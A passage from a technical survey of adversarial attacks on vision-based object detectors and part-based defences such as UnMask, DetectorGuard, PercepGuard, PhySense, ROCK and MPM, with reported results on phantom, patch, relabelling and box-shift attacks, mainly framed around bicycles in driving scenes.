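8. **Did the defence keep the same settings throughout?** One threshold and one set of parameters should cover every attack in the results.
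9. **Has anyone else attacked it?** This requires the code, the trained models and the part lists. Carlini could test AmI within months because Tao and colleagues had released their code.
10. **What classifier does the claim imply?** Compare the robust accuracy from Tramèr's formula with the best classifier for the same classes at half the budget.

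## Manipulations that keep the expected parts or remove the detection

A part check can give the wrong answer even when the part finder makes no mistake. If a van has a life-size photograph of a bicycle on its side, the detector reports a bicycle, the part finder finds two wheels, a saddle and a handlebar, and the check accepts the detection. Other manipulations remove the detection, so there is nothing to check, or change something a list of parts doesn't cover, such as the object's location.

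### Printed and projected bicycles

Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) have reacted to pictures as if they were real objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied "phantoms", flat images that an attacker projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X braked from 18 mph to 14 mph. A stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road. These cars are now several years old, so the tests don't show how a current one would react.

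The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for anything the camera reports. That is close to the cautious response recommended earlier for a cyclist who fails the part check, and one drawback of that response is that the car also brakes for projections. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of disguised uncrewed boats, stresses that an independent sensor helps only if the system explicitly looks for disagreement between the two sensors.

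Nassi and colleagues propose a countermeasure, GhostBusters, that needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one property of a detected road sign, and a fifth model combines their outputs. The first two columns of the table below describe the four networks. The other two are a guess at how the same properties would apply to bicycles, which GhostBusters was not built for.

| Property | What the network examines | Bicycle projected onto a road | Bicycle printed on a van |
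|---|---|---|---|
| Light | brightness of the object | too bright at night | normal |
| Surface | colour and texture inside the object | asphalt shows through | smooth, little to notice |
| Context | surroundings, with the object masked out | plausible place for a bicycle | odd place for a bicycle |
| Depth | how the image shifts between frames | flat on the ground | flat against the van |

Depth is probably the most useful of these for identifying a printed bicycle. A real bicycle is also nearly flat from the side, but the background visible between its tubes and spokes shifts at a different rate from the bicycle as the camera moves. In the picture on the van, the bicycle and everything visible inside its frame move together.

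GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantom signs with no false alarms. A single network trained for the same task detected 97.6%, also with no false alarms. The photographs came from night drives, with phantoms projected onto nine surfaces, so the result is weak evidence for other conditions. The test was also too small to show that false alarms would be rare in use. It had 5,108 images, some of them phantoms. Even if all had been genuine signs, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.06% (3/5,108) could have produced no false alarms. At the 300 detections a second assumed earlier, that rate would cause one false alarm roughly every six seconds.

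A printed picture doesn't glow, so it lacks the easiest clue that an object is only depicted. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a printing house's network and embeds a road sign in an advertisement for a bus or billboard. Drivers don't notice the sign, but a driver-assistance system detects it. Some depictions need no attacker. For example, the bicycle symbol painted on a cycle lane has the expected wheels, frame and handlebar.

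Earlier frames can help detect a phantom that appears suddenly, because real bicycles rarely do. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this idea to lidar by predicting from past motion where objects should be and comparing the predictions with the detections. It reports a 98% success rate in detecting fake cars, but leaves to future work attacks that insert the fake car into many successive frames. A picture on a van is there from the first frame, so such a check would have no sudden appearance to detect.

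### Hidden objects and the reverse check

If an attack stops the detector from reporting a bicycle, the part check never runs. The obvious remedy is to run it in reverse and look for parts that no reported object accounts for:

1. The part finder searches the whole image, not just the detected boxes.
2. The program crosses off each part that lies inside a detected box of a class that has such a part.
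3. If several of the remaining parts lie close together and fit one class, the program raises an alarm.

Finding two wheels, a saddle and a handlebar within two metres of each other, but no bicycle, would be strong evidence that the detector missed one. The second step has to compare part names as well as positions, because the hidden bicycle may be in front of a parked car. The car's box would then account for the wheels, since cars have wheels, but not for the saddle.

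This reverse check is a proposal, and UnMask doesn't include it. *VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, comes close to it. To expose attacks on tracking, it uses pose estimation to locate an object's components and matches them with the objects that the detector and tracker report.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes a related defence that has a mathematical guarantee and looks for signs of any object instead of named parts. An ordinary detector supplies the boxes, and a second network marks the places where there seems to be an object. The program then erases the marks inside each box. If a dense cluster of marks remains, it raises an alert; otherwise it outputs the detector's boxes unchanged. It also keeps the detector's box when the second network misses an object that the detector found.

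The guarantee depends on how little of the image each feature in the second network depends on. An adversarial patch p pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction, where r is the width of the region that one feature covers and s is the spacing between regions. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the result is 8. The patch can therefore corrupt at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 × 416 image, or less than 3%. In a typical detector each feature covers a much larger region, so the same patch could corrupt most of them.

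The second network also sets all negative evidence to zero, so a patch can at most erase the positive evidence it touches. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal erase that evidence for every possible patch position and test whether enough remains to form a cluster. If enough always remains, the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert under attack from any single patch of that size, even if the attacker knows the whole defence.

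These are the results with the detector YOLOv4 and a 32 × 32 patch. KITTI is a collection of driving photographs.

| Photographs | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch close by | Certified, patch on the object | Clean images with a false alert | Average precision, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 92.9% → 92.4% |
| COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 73.6% → 73.4% |
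| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 93.1% → 92.4% |

If the attacker can put the patch anywhere on the object, such as on a cyclist's jersey, the guarantee covers only about one object in 50 in the driving photographs. One reason is that 44.6% of the KITTI objects are smaller than the patch. An attack on an uncertified object may still trigger an alert, but is not guaranteed to.

The loss of precision is small, and with two graphics cards the defence adds less than a millisecond per KITTI image. On a single card, the time per image rises from about 56 to 101 milliseconds. The false alerts are harder to accept, because at 30 frames a second a rate of 1.7% means one about every two seconds on average, and each alert replaces all the detections in that frame.

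DetectorGuard's proof covers a single patch, but not faint changes spread over the whole image, which is how Chow and colleagues hid the cyclist. It also ignores labels, so a bicycle reported as a bird still counts as detected. Xiang and Mittal accept this because a car that detects an obstacle under the wrong name can still stop. A part check could catch these wrong labels, since it examines the label of every box that DetectorGuard lets through.

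Compared with DetectorGuard, the reverse check would show an operator what the detector had probably missed, and it could reuse the existing part finder. But unlike DetectorGuard, a standard part finder doesn't limit what a patch can corrupt, so a patch that hides the bicycle from the detector might hide the wheels too. The reverse check would also raise false alarms outside a bicycle repair shop, where wheels and saddles lie around without a bicycle.

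### Classes that share parts, and evidence from motion

A bicycle relabelled "motorbike" can pass the check because the two part lists are similar, and adding parts to the lists helps only if those parts are visible to the camera. Motion provides separate evidence, and *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard to use it against relabelling.

PercepGuard works on an object's track, which is the position, height and width of its box in each frame. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the object's class from these positions and sizes alone. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, a car relabelled "person" has a box that is too wide and often moves too fast.

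On real driving videos, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of adversarial-patch attacks, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. An adaptive attacker who also reshaped the bounding boxes reduced detection to 85.6%. Man and colleagues then gave the network the speed of its own vehicle and the object's relative speed, and detection in a simulator rose to 99%. An attacker can make a car's box tall and narrow like a person's, but an object labelled as a person is still suspicious if it keeps pace with traffic at 50 km/h. In road tests with a screen or a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks.

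Other groups had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians to the detector. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.781. A 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, with equal numbers of attacked and unattacked tracks, would give about 0.97. The paper was promoting a rival defence, but it followed PercepGuard's settings. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks drones that follow a target by camera. PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of attacks by one version of FlyTrap, less than PercepGuard's published false-alarm rate of about 5%.

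Speed can separate a bicycle from a motorbike, but mainly when the object is moving fast. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of motorbikes but only 1% of bicycles on a road exceed 45 km/h while in view. Seeing the object exceed that speed favours the motorbike by 40 to 1. Not seeing it do so favours the bicycle by only 0.99/0.60, or about 1.7 to 1, so the two remain hard to tell apart in slow traffic. Speed would also expose the picture of a bicycle on a van travelling at 80 km/h, but a check on speed alone would also reject a real bicycle on a car's roof rack.

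Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combine motion with several other kinds of evidence. Their program estimates each object's position and size in three dimensions, then examines its texture, its behaviour over time and its interactions with other objects, such as a car slowing down at a stop sign. It chooses labels for the whole scene together, using a score of the form

E = Σᵢ U(yᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ B(yᵢ, yⱼ)

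where yᵢ is the label of object i, U measures how badly the label fits that object's own properties, and B measures how badly two labels fit the way the objects interact. The program looks for the labels with the lowest total, and learns from data how much each property should count for each class. Where these labels differ from the detector's, it can correct the detector as well as raise an alarm.

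PhySense detected and corrected more than 99% of misclassified objects in tests on driving datasets and in a simulator. It defends against relabelling, so that figure doesn't apply to hidden objects or to pictures of objects. Yu and colleagues also tested it on the road with a Tesla Model 3, using printed, displayed and projected attacks. They describe it as "not bulletproof" against attackers who know about it, though harder to defeat. Size and texture could help distinguish a bicycle from a motorbike even when both are moving slowly.

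The 2026 boat study extends PercepGuard's approach by measuring motion with a separate sensor, so an attacker who wants a boat's motion to fit the false label has to change how the boat moves. That may defeat the purpose of the disguise. The study also tested adversarial patches on the hulls, which didn't change the label but stopped the detector from reporting some boats. An attempt to change a boat's label can therefore hide the boat instead, and comparing label and motion can't catch that.

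### Errors in position, size and number

A class-part table doesn't specify where the object is, how large it is or how many there are. A box around a bicycle 1.7 m long, seen from the side, can be half a metre too far to the left and still contain most of the bicycle's parts. The overlap between the false and the true box is

IoU = (1.7 − 0.5) / (1.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

so the usual test of a detector, which requires at least 0.5, would count the shifted box as correct. For a car planning to pass the cyclist, half a metre can be the difference between a safe distance and a collision.

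Errors in size can have a similar effect. If a system uses the height of the box to estimate distance, a box 20% too short makes a bicycle 20 m away appear 25 m away. Both wheels may still be mostly inside the box.

Small shifts are also hard for other checks to detect. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) moved boxes slightly to mislead the software that predicts where other vehicles will go. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied vehicles that share what their sensors detect. CAD, an existing consistency check, caught only 4.6% of false positions less than half a metre from the true one, because the two largely overlapped. The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, was unaffected by this distance but caught only 9% to 15% of a simpler version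 of the attack that left fewer traces in the shared data.

Large shifts are easier to catch. If an attack moves the bicycle's box into the next lane, the box no longer contains any parts, and the part check rejects it. The reverse check would then find the bicycle's parts where the box used to be. Earlier frames also help. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gave a language model seven frames of detections. In one case, an attack moved the box of the car ahead into the left lane from the fourth frame on, and the model identified the inconsistency.

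That example depends on three correct frames before the attack. An adversarial patch on a cyclist's jersey may work from the moment the cyclist comes into view, leaving no correct frames for comparison. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) lists sudden appearances, disappearances and jumps as signs of an attack that may not be apparent in a single frame, but an attack that is consistent from start to finish produces none of these signs.

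Errors in number are easier to fix. If a detector reports one bicycle three times in overlapping boxes, the same two wheels can satisfy the check for all three. If it reports three parked bicycles as one, the extra wheels don't affect a rule that requires only at least one wheel. The program can count parts and assign each one to a single object, as the matching step in VOGUES suggests, so that two wheels support only one bicycle.

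### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Most experiments limit pixel changes for researchers' convenience, but a real attacker need not keep to those limits. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without them, using the same two classes as UnMask's illustration. Defenders submit a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive its code and trained weights and can submit any image, including a photograph from an odd angle or a realistic computer rendering. They win if all the human judges see one class and the program answers with the other.

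A single successful attack breaks a defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would earn half the prize money. A defence may abstain on every image that an attacker submits, but it may abstain on no more than 20% of a private set of ordinary photographs and must get the rest right.

The contest needs a strict definition of an unambiguous bicycle, because otherwise an attacker could win with a picture that confuses people too. At least three judges must agree that the image definitely contains a bicycle and definitely doesn't contain a bird, even a toy or drawing of one. The largest bicycle must fill at least half the image, lie completely within the frame and have nothing in front of it. It must also be a real bicycle and not a depiction, although photorealistic renderings are allowed. The judges must confirm that the bicycle is "complete", but the instructions explain this as not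 extending beyond the image, so a bicycle without pedals could qualify if all the judges were sure it was a bicycle.

These rules suit a part check unusually well because they exclude printed bicycles and most causes of false alarms, and because the two classes share no parts. The program could answer "bicycle" only when the parts agree with the label, and otherwise abstain. By the earlier estimates for 83% recall per part, requiring two of three parts would keep abstentions within the 20% limit, but requiring all three would not.

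The attackers would still have a great advantage. They could optimise an image against the classifier and the part finder together, as in the adaptive attacks described earlier, and change it as much as they liked as long as people still saw a bicycle. UnMask's best result, detecting 96.75% of attacks, would not be enough to win, because the defence loses if it misses a single image.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the main contest. They warned that success in the warm-up would prove little, and illustrated this with a deliberately useless defence that adds random noise to the image and rounds the output to 0 or 1. This stops two of the three attacks without making the classifier any more reliable. No winner of the main contest seems to have been announced, so the contest is useful here as a test design.

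### Which evidence covers which gap

The table applies to cases where the part finder works correctly and the attacker hasn't also manipulated the additional evidence. Several of the suggestions, including the reverse check, still need testing on bicycles.

| Manipulation | Verdict of the part check | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle printed on a van | accepts | depth, surroundings, speed of the van |
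| Bicycle projected onto a road | accepts | light, surface, depth, sudden appearance, lidar |
| Bicycle hidden by a patch | none, since there is no detection | unexplained parts, DetectorGuard, earlier frames, lidar |
| Bicycle hidden by faint changes to the whole image | none, since there is no detection | unexplained parts, earlier frames, lidar |
| Bicycle relabelled "motorbike" | often accepts | size, texture, parts that only one of them has; speed only rarely |
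| Motorbike relabelled "bicycle" | accepts if the chain wheel is not required | high speed, size, an engine or exhaust pipe |
| Box shifted by half a metre | usually accepts | position measured by lidar or radar |
| Box moved to another lane | rejects the empty box | unexplained parts at the true position, earlier frames |
| Box too small, so the bicycle seems farther away | usually accepts | distance measured by lidar or radar |
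| One bicycle reported as three | may accept all three | assigning each wheel to only one bicycle |
| Bicycle altered without limit and labelled "bird" | rejects if wheels are found | abstaining when label and parts disagree |

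## Recognisers that are built from parts from the start

A part check tests a label that an ordinary model has already assigned. A recogniser built from parts derives the label from the parts themselves, so it outputs "bicycle" because it found wheels, a frame and a saddle. It does this for every image, whereas UnMask does it only when relabelling an image it has flagged. Such a recogniser has no separate label to compare with the parts, so it does not flag images. The relevant measure is how often it labels altered images correctly.

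### Constellations, capsules and compositional networks

In 1998 Burl and colleagues modelled an object as a constellation of parts. According to Li and colleagues, who built the recogniser ROCK, Burl's program maximised the sum of two terms, which measured how strongly the part detectors responded and how well the arrangement fitted the object. Researchers later designed capsule networks to learn such arrangements. These neural networks replace single neurons with groups whose outputs encode whether a part is present and how it relates to the others. Capsule networks are hard to scale up to ImageNet, and several studies found them no more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary networks.

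Kortylewski, Yuille and colleagues introduced compositional networks in 2020 to recognise objects that are partly hidden. These networks replace the last layers of an ordinary network with a model of how local features are arranged on an object. At each position, the program compares how well the feature is explained by the object and by something in front of it. A hidden wheel then counts only slightly against "bicycle". *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) applied compositional networks to adversarial patches, which also cover part of an object. Against black-box patch attacks, they did better than ordinary networks with adversarial training, although they had trouble with traffic signs that differ only in small details.

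The parts in these networks are clusters of similar features without names, so nobody can compare them with a list of parts such as "saddle" and "pedal". Kortylewski and Yuille then helped to create PartImageNet, whose outlines of named parts made the next group of recognisers possible.

### How ROCK turns parts into a label

ROCK works in five steps:

1. A segmentation network divides the image into 28 × 28 cells. For each cell it outputs a probability for every part of every class, and one for the background.
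2. The program considers one class at a time. If the background is at least as probable as all the parts of that class together, the cell counts as background. Otherwise the cell gets the most probable part of that class.
3. For each part, the program keeps the largest connected region and discards the rest as probable mistakes.
4. It tests which parts touch. Each class has a list of pairs that should, such as a bird's head and torso.
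5. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest one.

The score of class c is

S_c = Σᵣ wᵣ · mᵣ · Pᵣ

where the sum runs over the pairs on the list for that class. The weight wᵣ is the pair's share of all listed pairs in the training images, as described earlier. The factor mᵣ is 1 if the program finds both parts and they touch, and 0 if not. Pᵣ measures how confident the network is in the pair. It adds up, over all cells in the two regions, the highest probability of any part of that class.

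Take a photograph of a bicycle, with invented numbers. Suppose that the training images contain 900 wheels touching a frame, 700 saddles touching a frame and 400 handlebars touching a frame. The weights are then 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The network finds a wheel of 60 cells with a probability of 0.8 each, a frame of 40 cells at 0.7 and a saddle of 10 cells at 0.6. It also finds the handlebar, but a gap separates it from the frame, so that pair adds nothing. The sums for the three touching parts are 48, 28 and 6, and the score for "bicycle" is

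0.45 × (48 + 28) + 0.35 × (28 + 6) ≈ 46

Suppose an attack has also made the network report a bird's torso of 50 cells and a head of 15 cells, each at 0.5. If they don't touch, "bird" scores 0. If they touch and the pair has a weight of 0.4, "bird" scores 0.4 × (25 + 7.5) = 13, still well below "bicycle". A check that compares only names would count both parts either way.

The procedure keeps one region per part, so it loses a second wheel unless the front and back wheels have separate labels. It also seems to favour classes with few parts, as UnMask's similarity score did. The weights of a class add up to 1, so the score is an average over its pairs. In ROCK's version of PASCAL-Part, a train has only two parts, so its single pair includes all of them, whereas a bird's head and torso are only some of its parts. An object without parts, such as a basketball, has no pairs, so ROCK can't recognise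 it.

### ROCK under attack

Li and colleagues tested ROCK mainly on two sets of photographs. One has 8,609 pictures from ten PASCAL-Part classes, which don't include bicycles. The other has 20,509 pictures from 125 PartImageNet classes. Judging by their ImageNet codes, these classes include the mountain bike, tandem, tricycle and unicycle, but the published accuracies are averages over all 125 classes.

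ROCK was compared with three ordinary classifiers: a ResNet-50, the larger ResNeXt-101, and a modified ResNet-50 with the same backbone as ROCK. On unattacked images, ROCK was about as accurate as the others, with 80.7% on PASCAL-Part and 66.7% on PartImageNet. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, against attackers without access to the model. The limit is the most an attacker may change each pixel, measured in brightness levels.

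| Attack | Limit | PASCAL-Part: ordinary classifiers | PASCAL-Part: ROCK | PartImageNet: ordinary classifiers | PartImageNet: ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the ResNet-50 | 8 | 23.4–29.9 | 50.0 | 9.3–12.0 | 33.9 |
| Transfer from the modified ResNet-50 | 8 | 11.1–13.6 | 29.5 | 13.4–17.0 | 21.5 |
| Queries, SPSA | 8 | 9.8–10.8 | 52.3 | 4.7–5.7 | 24.6 |
| Queries, NES | 8 | 9.4–11.3 | 51.3 | 4.9–5.4 | 27.0 |
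| Queries, RayS | 4 | 9.8–12.2 | 22.5 | 5.3–9.0 | 16.1 |

The transfer attacks in the table used PGD. ROCK did much worse against them when the attacker's model had the same backbone as ROCK. This is further evidence for giving a part finder a different backbone from the detector it checks.

SPSA and NES send slightly different versions of an image to the model and estimate the gradient from its outputs, using 5,120 queries per image. RayS uses only the final label. At a limit of 4 levels on PASCAL-Part, ROCK's accuracy was 60.5% under SPSA but 22.5% under RayS. ROCK's high accuracy under SPSA and NES therefore understates what an attacker could achieve.

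An attacker with full access faces one obstacle. The test of whether two parts touch has a yes-or-no result, which gives an attack algorithm no gradient. Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around it:

- The untargeted attack pushes each cell away from its correct part.
- The targeted attack pushes the cells towards the parts of another image, for example from a bird's to a cat's.
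- The background attack tries to make every part disappear.
- The random attack assigns each cell a random part, which breaks up the connected regions.
- The importance attack leaves out the touching test and attacks the rest of the score, including the weights.

| Attack | PASCAL-Part, limit 1 | PASCAL-Part, limit 2 | PartImageNet, limit 0.5 | PartImageNet, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 35.5 | 9.4 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
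| Targeted | 36.5 | 8.8 | 40.5 | 17.8 |
| Background | 33.1 | 10.6 | 36.7 | 14.1 |
| Random | 29.0 | 8.6 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| Importance | 28.2 | 8.7 | 31.3 | 10.7 |
| Best ordinary classifier, under PGD | 5.4 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 5.4 |

ROCK did better than the ordinary classifiers in every column. But the attacks were limited to tiny changes, at most 2 of 255 levels, and at 2 levels ROCK got fewer than one in ten PASCAL-Part images right. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, reduced this further to 5.7%. Deriving the label from parts is therefore not enough to protect a recogniser against an attacker who has the model.

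ROCK helps more when combined with adversarial training. With the strongest training method that Li and colleagues tried and a limit of 8 levels, ROCK classified 31.7% of the PASCAL-Part images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 25.1% to 28.8% for the ordinary classifiers. On PartImageNet, ROCK got 17.3% right and the ordinary classifiers got 9.7% to 14.2%. With the most basic form of adversarial training, ROCK's lead over the best ordinary classifier shrank to 1.3 percentage points on both sets.

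In the same experiments, ROCK's measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. Against the most strongly trained ROCK, at 8 levels on PASCAL-Part, four of the five adaptive attacks left an accuracy of at least 42.7%, but the importance attack reduced it to 32.6%. If Li and colleagues had tried only the attacks on the segmentation network, ROCK would have looked ten points more robust than it was.

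### A segmenter followed by a very small classifier

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) used a segmentation network to map each part of an object and a very small neural network to predict the class from these maps alone. Unlike ROCK, the model has no yes-or-no test. Every step has a gradient, so standard attacks can be run against the whole model. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, had earlier broken ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

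There are four versions of the small classifier, which differ in how it gets the parts:

- The downsampled version shrinks each map to a 4 × 4 grid.
- The bounding-box version reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence, two coordinates for the centre, and the spread in each direction.
- The pixel version adds up the scores of all parts of a class in each pixel, then averages over the image. It ignores where the parts are.
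- The two-headed version classifies from the segmenter's inner features and doesn't use the finished maps.

In the bounding-box version, let p(h) be the share of a wheel's map that lies in row h. The vertical centre and spread of the wheel are then

c = Σₕ p(h) · h and σ = √( Σₕ p(h) · (h − c)² )

These values change only gradually as the image changes, which makes the model easier to train and its performance harder to overestimate in a test.

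The segmenter and the classifier learn together. The training program minimises

L = (1 − a) · L_label + a · L_parts

where L_label is the error in the class, L_parts is the error in the part maps, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. During adversarial training, the program alters each image to make L_label as large as possible and then trains on the altered image.

Sitawarin and colleagues used three sets of images. The first has the 11 broad groups of PartImageNet, which include bicycles and birds, so it is the closest any of these recognisers' tests comes to the case of a bicycle mistaken for a bird, though the results are again averages over all groups. The second consists of people and vehicles (cars, trucks and buses) cut out of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The third has five PASCAL-Part classes: aeroplane, bird, car, cat and dog.

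Each entry in the table gives two accuracies in per cent, first without an attack and then under AutoAttack with a limit of 8 levels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the model's output differs between the original and the altered image. A smaller penalty raises accuracy on ordinary images and lowers it on attacked ones.

| Training | Model | PartImageNet groups | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
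|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 74.7 / 37.7 | 79.5 / 68.4 | 47.1 / 37.8 |
| Adversarial training | Downsampled | 85.6 / 39.4 | 94.8 / 70.2 | 49.6 / 38.5 |
| Adversarial training | Bounding-box | 86.5 / 39.2 | 94.2 / 69.9 | 52.2 / 38.5 |
| TRADES, small penalty | ResNet-50 | 90.6 / 7.7 | 96.7 / 52.5 | 80.2 / 12.6 |
| TRADES, small penalty | Downsampled | 90.9 / 19.8 | 97.1 / 62.5 | 83.1 / 29.9 |
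| TRADES, small penalty | Bounding-box | 90.8 / 24.1 | 97.1 / 63.0 | 88.5 / 29.5 |

With ordinary adversarial training, the part models gained 11 to 12 percentage points on unattacked PartImageNet photographs but less than 2 on attacked ones. With TRADES tuned to classify about 91% of unattacked photographs correctly, they gained 12 to 16 points under attack. However, the ResNet-50 had almost no protection left at this setting, and the part models still got at least three quarters of the attacked photographs wrong. Parts seem to do more to reduce the accuracy that adversarial training loses on ordinary images than to raise the protection it can reach.

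Without adversarial training, they give no protection at this limit. A downsampled model with normal training correctly classified 95.2% of unattacked PartImageNet photographs but 0.0% under AutoAttack, the same as a ResNet-50.

### What happens to the part maps

Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked the segmenter directly, which comes close to testing UnMask's assumption that parts are hard to fake. The segmenter's accuracy fell below 10% with normal training but stayed above 60% with adversarial training. UnMask's part finder is a different network, and Freitas and colleagues describe no adversarial training for it, so an attacker who targeted it could probably fool it easily.

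Sitawarin and colleagues tried several ways of using the segmenter to attack the whole model. Adding the error in the part maps to the attacker's objective weakened the attack, and the downsampled model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 57.5% as the error's weight rose from 0 to 0.9. Fooling the segmenter first and then the whole model sometimes worked slightly better than ordinary PGD, but never better than AutoAttack. When the limit rose to 32 levels, accuracy on all three sets dropped below 2%, as expected when nothing blocks the attack's gradients.

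When an attack succeeded, the segmenter still separated the object from its background and outlined most of the parts correctly, but it gave many of them the wrong names. If an attack made a bicycle pass as a bird, for example, the segmenter might outline the wheel correctly but call it a wing. A part check that uses only names is vulnerable to this kind of error. A check on shape might do better, for example by testing whether a supposed wing is round, but none of these studies tried it.

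### Parts at the scale of ImageNet

Li and colleagues criticise both designs in the January 2026 paper on PartImageNet++. They say the tests used small collections of objects that divide easily into parts, in one case with only 11 broad groups. Two-stage models also need extra parameters and use the outlines only at low resolution. ROCK includes a step without a gradient, which could make it look more robust than it is. Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu worked on both ROCK and PartImageNet++, so they are partly criticising their own earlier work.

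The objection about parameters depends on the number of parts. With 125 classes, ROCK has 10.9 million parameters, fewer than half as many as a ResNet-50. But a model that outputs a map for each of the 3,308 part categories in PartImageNet++ has 60.9 million.

Their own model, MPM, uses parts only during training. It is a ResNet-50 with small additional layers that use the network's inner features at three resolutions (7 × 7, 14 × 14 and 28 × 28) to predict the part outlines, so the network has to learn features that contain information about wheels and saddles. Removing these layers after training leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters. The model comes from work that Li and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024.

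PartImageNet++ covers 100,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images. A separate segmenter, trained on those, outlined the parts in the rest. The segmenter was given the correct class of each image, so it could rule out a bird's head on a cat. These additional outlines were essential. With only the hand-drawn outlines, MPM classified 33.0% of attacked images correctly, fewer than the same network without any parts.

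These are the results for all 1,000 classes, in per cent. All four models had adversarial training with a limit of 4 levels. The two-stage model follows the design of Sitawarin and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters in use | Unattacked | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no parts | 25.6 million | 67.1 | 38.1 | 12.6 |
| MPM, hand-drawn outlines only | 25.6 million | 65.5 | 33.0 | 9.4 |
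| Two-stage model | 60.9 million | 67.3 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| MPM, all outlines | 25.6 million | 67.8 | 39.1 | 13.6 |

Using parts raised accuracy by one percentage point at either limit. The gain was larger (24.3% instead of 21.6%) against an attack that limited the overall size of the change, a type the models had not seen in training. Averaged over four kinds of attack, MPM scored 20.8%, the same network without parts 19.3%, and the best earlier ResNet-50 17.1%. A better training recipe therefore contributed more than the parts did. MPM's lead of 0.4 to 0.6 points over the two-stage model is too small to show that it is more robust, but MPM reaches about the same accuracy with far fewer parameters.

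Li and colleagues also compared MPM with the published results of the two earlier designs, at a limit of 8 levels. On ROCK's 125 classes, MPM got 18.9% right and ROCK got 17.3%. On the 11 broad groups, MPM got 43.7% right and the downsampled model got 39.4%. They warn that the comparison isn't direct, because MPM was trained on far more images.

Li and colleagues initialised the backbone of a Faster R-CNN object detector with MPM, trained the detector adversarially and tested it on COCO. Its average precision was 30.3% without an attack, 14.8% under an attack on the labels and 19.8% under an attack on the boxes. When the backbone was initialised with the same network trained without parts, the figures were 29.9%, 14.5% and 19.3%. Training with parts therefore improved average precision by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

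### How much of the gain comes from parts

Outlining a whole bicycle takes less work than outlining its wheels, saddle and frame, and all three studies tested whether whole-object outlines are enough. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. The rows can't be compared because the images, limits and training differ.

| Study | Limit | No outlines | Whole objects outlined | Parts outlined |
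|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCK, PASCAL-Part, normal training | 1 | 5.4 | 14.4 | 19.4 |
| Downsampled model, adversarial training | 8 | 39.6 | 37.9–39.3 | 39.4 |
| MPM, adversarial training | 4 | 38.1 | 37.3 | 39.1 |

For ROCK, the last column shows a version without the rules about touching parts. ROCK's largest gain comes from outlining anything at all, and outlining parts adds another five points. In adversarially trained models, outlines hardly affect accuracy under attack. In the downsampled model, they mainly improved accuracy on unattacked images, from 76.9% without outlines to 81.3–83.5% with outlines of whole objects and 85.6% with outlines of parts.

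ROCK's rules raised its accuracy from 19.4% to 28.2% at a limit of 1, and from 1.7% to 8.6% at a limit of 2. Weighting the rules by frequency contributed less than one point of this gain. The rules include the only step that has no gradient, so the criticism in the PartImageNet++ paper casts doubt on this part of ROCK's advantage. The five adaptive attacks reduce that doubt but don't remove it. On unattacked images, the rules lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 80.7%.

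Sitawarin and colleagues found that the position of parts added little to accuracy under attack. When they shrank each part map to a single value, which recorded how much of the image the part covered but not where it was, accuracy under attack was 39.9%, the same as for a 4 × 4 grid with the same training settings. This gives some support to UnMask's method of comparing part names and ignoring positions, at least for classes as different as birds and bicycles. Distinguishing a bicycle from a motorbike might require more than part names.

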